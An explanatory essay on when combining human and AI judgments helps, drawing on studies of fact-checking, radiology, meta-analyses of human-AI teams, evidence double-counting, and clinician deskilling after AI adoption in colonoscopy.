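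The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it does worse than the less accurate party. The one exception is that either party can safely overrule the other when completely certain, as with a broken leg. Being 95% sure is not enough, because an estimate that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the other party disagrees.

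The theorem is about guarantees, so a rule may still work well in a particular hospital. Peng and colleagues note that combinations succeed when errors are independent or when somebody has a record of both parties' judgements and the outcomes. A hospital with such a record for these 100 patients would see that disagreement meant the patient was healthy, and could then get 85 right.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a record of this kind to divide cases between people and an AI. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The researchers measured participants' accuracy at each level of this estimate, worked out which statements to leave to the AI, and tested that division in a second experiment.

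| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than using the AI alone or showing people its estimate for every statement. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements left to them added almost nothing. The gain over the AI alone was modest, but the best formula the researchers could build from the human and AI estimates reached only 75.3%.

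Dividing cases between a person and a model works less well when the person has to decide which ones to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually don't know everything relevant to that choice, so they sort cases into rough categories. For example, a doctor might hand over all "simple fractures" without noticing the few that the model reads badly.

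### Deciding after seeing the model's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

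The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
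| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

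*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results for people who worked with a chatbot, but it mainly compares them with people working alone, which is the easier standard to beat. In its second dataset, where people only received advice, the teams gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. The paper also reports that skill at working with AI is only moderately related to skill at solving problems alone, so a company's best analyst may not be the person who uses a model most effectively.

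People may get better at working with a model through practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. Joint results were somewhat better in the studies that did, but the difference is tentative. People in the other studies had no way to learn when the AI was wrong, so the review's averages may understate how well experienced users perform with AI.

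### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked more closely at how experts misuse a good prediction. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the participants when judged against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists.

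Clinical history made the radiologists about 4% more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The AI's estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when it was unsure. A formula that optimally combined the two sets of estimates would have been more accurate than either alone.

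The researchers found two errors that together explain this. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate far too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own. Both estimates were based on the same X-ray, so the radiologists had already taken into account much of the information in the AI's estimate.

An example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much it matters whether a doctor and an AI make independent errors. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags mean 83% if the errors are independent. But if the doctor and the AI always flag the same people because they respond to the same shadow on a scan, two flags still mean only 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation would greatly overestimate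 the risk.

The same paper models how this double-counting affects decisions as AI improves. In its main example, the person already has two-thirds of the cues the AI uses. A weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. Once the AI's information is about 0.7 times as precise as the person's, the two together do better than either alone, but once it is 1.1 times as precise, the AI does better without the person. If more than three-quarters of the cues overlap, the pair never does best. These results assume that people keep double-counting. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something, as long as she had any information of her own.

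Radiologists can't easily separate their own findings from the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that until radiologists learn to do this, most patients should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

### When the model improves

In the fact-checking experiment, the best division left 45.5% of statements to people and was predicted to beat GPT-4o alone by 2.3 percentage points. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. People's share fell to 13.9% and the predicted gain to 0.4 points. Nobody tested the new division on people, but the calculation clearly suggests that people add less when the model is stronger. Even the remaining gain may be partly overstated, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's supposed errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous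 in 12.

These participants were amateurs, and a professional who sees things the model doesn't has more to offer. But that advantage may not last either. The radiologists benefited from clinical histories, which a machine can read but which privacy law and practical difficulties kept out of the AI's training data. A hospital that gives its model the histories, the nurses' notes and a video of the patient walking in will reduce what a doctor adds. Doctors can also record some of what is still missing, such as what a patient said in the corridor.

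### Loss of skill

People may also become less able to contribute. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw the AI's estimates spent about 8% less time on each statement and looked at fewer outside sources. The effect on the quality of their own information was small, but the experiment was too short to show the effects of years of AI use. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't cover long-term skill either.

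Some evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths during examinations of the large bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time.

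Dividing cases between a model and an expert could also weaken the expert's sense that something is wrong, which depends on seeing many ordinary cases. A nurse who examines only the children a model has flagged will have less sense of how a healthy child normally looks.

To stay in practice, experts can judge a random sample of cases before they see the model's answer. This also gives a hospital a record of both judgments on the same cases, which it needs to decide how much weight to give each or how to divide cases between the experts and the model. However, it takes up experts' time on cases the model could have handled, and nobody yet knows how many cases are enough to preserve a skill.
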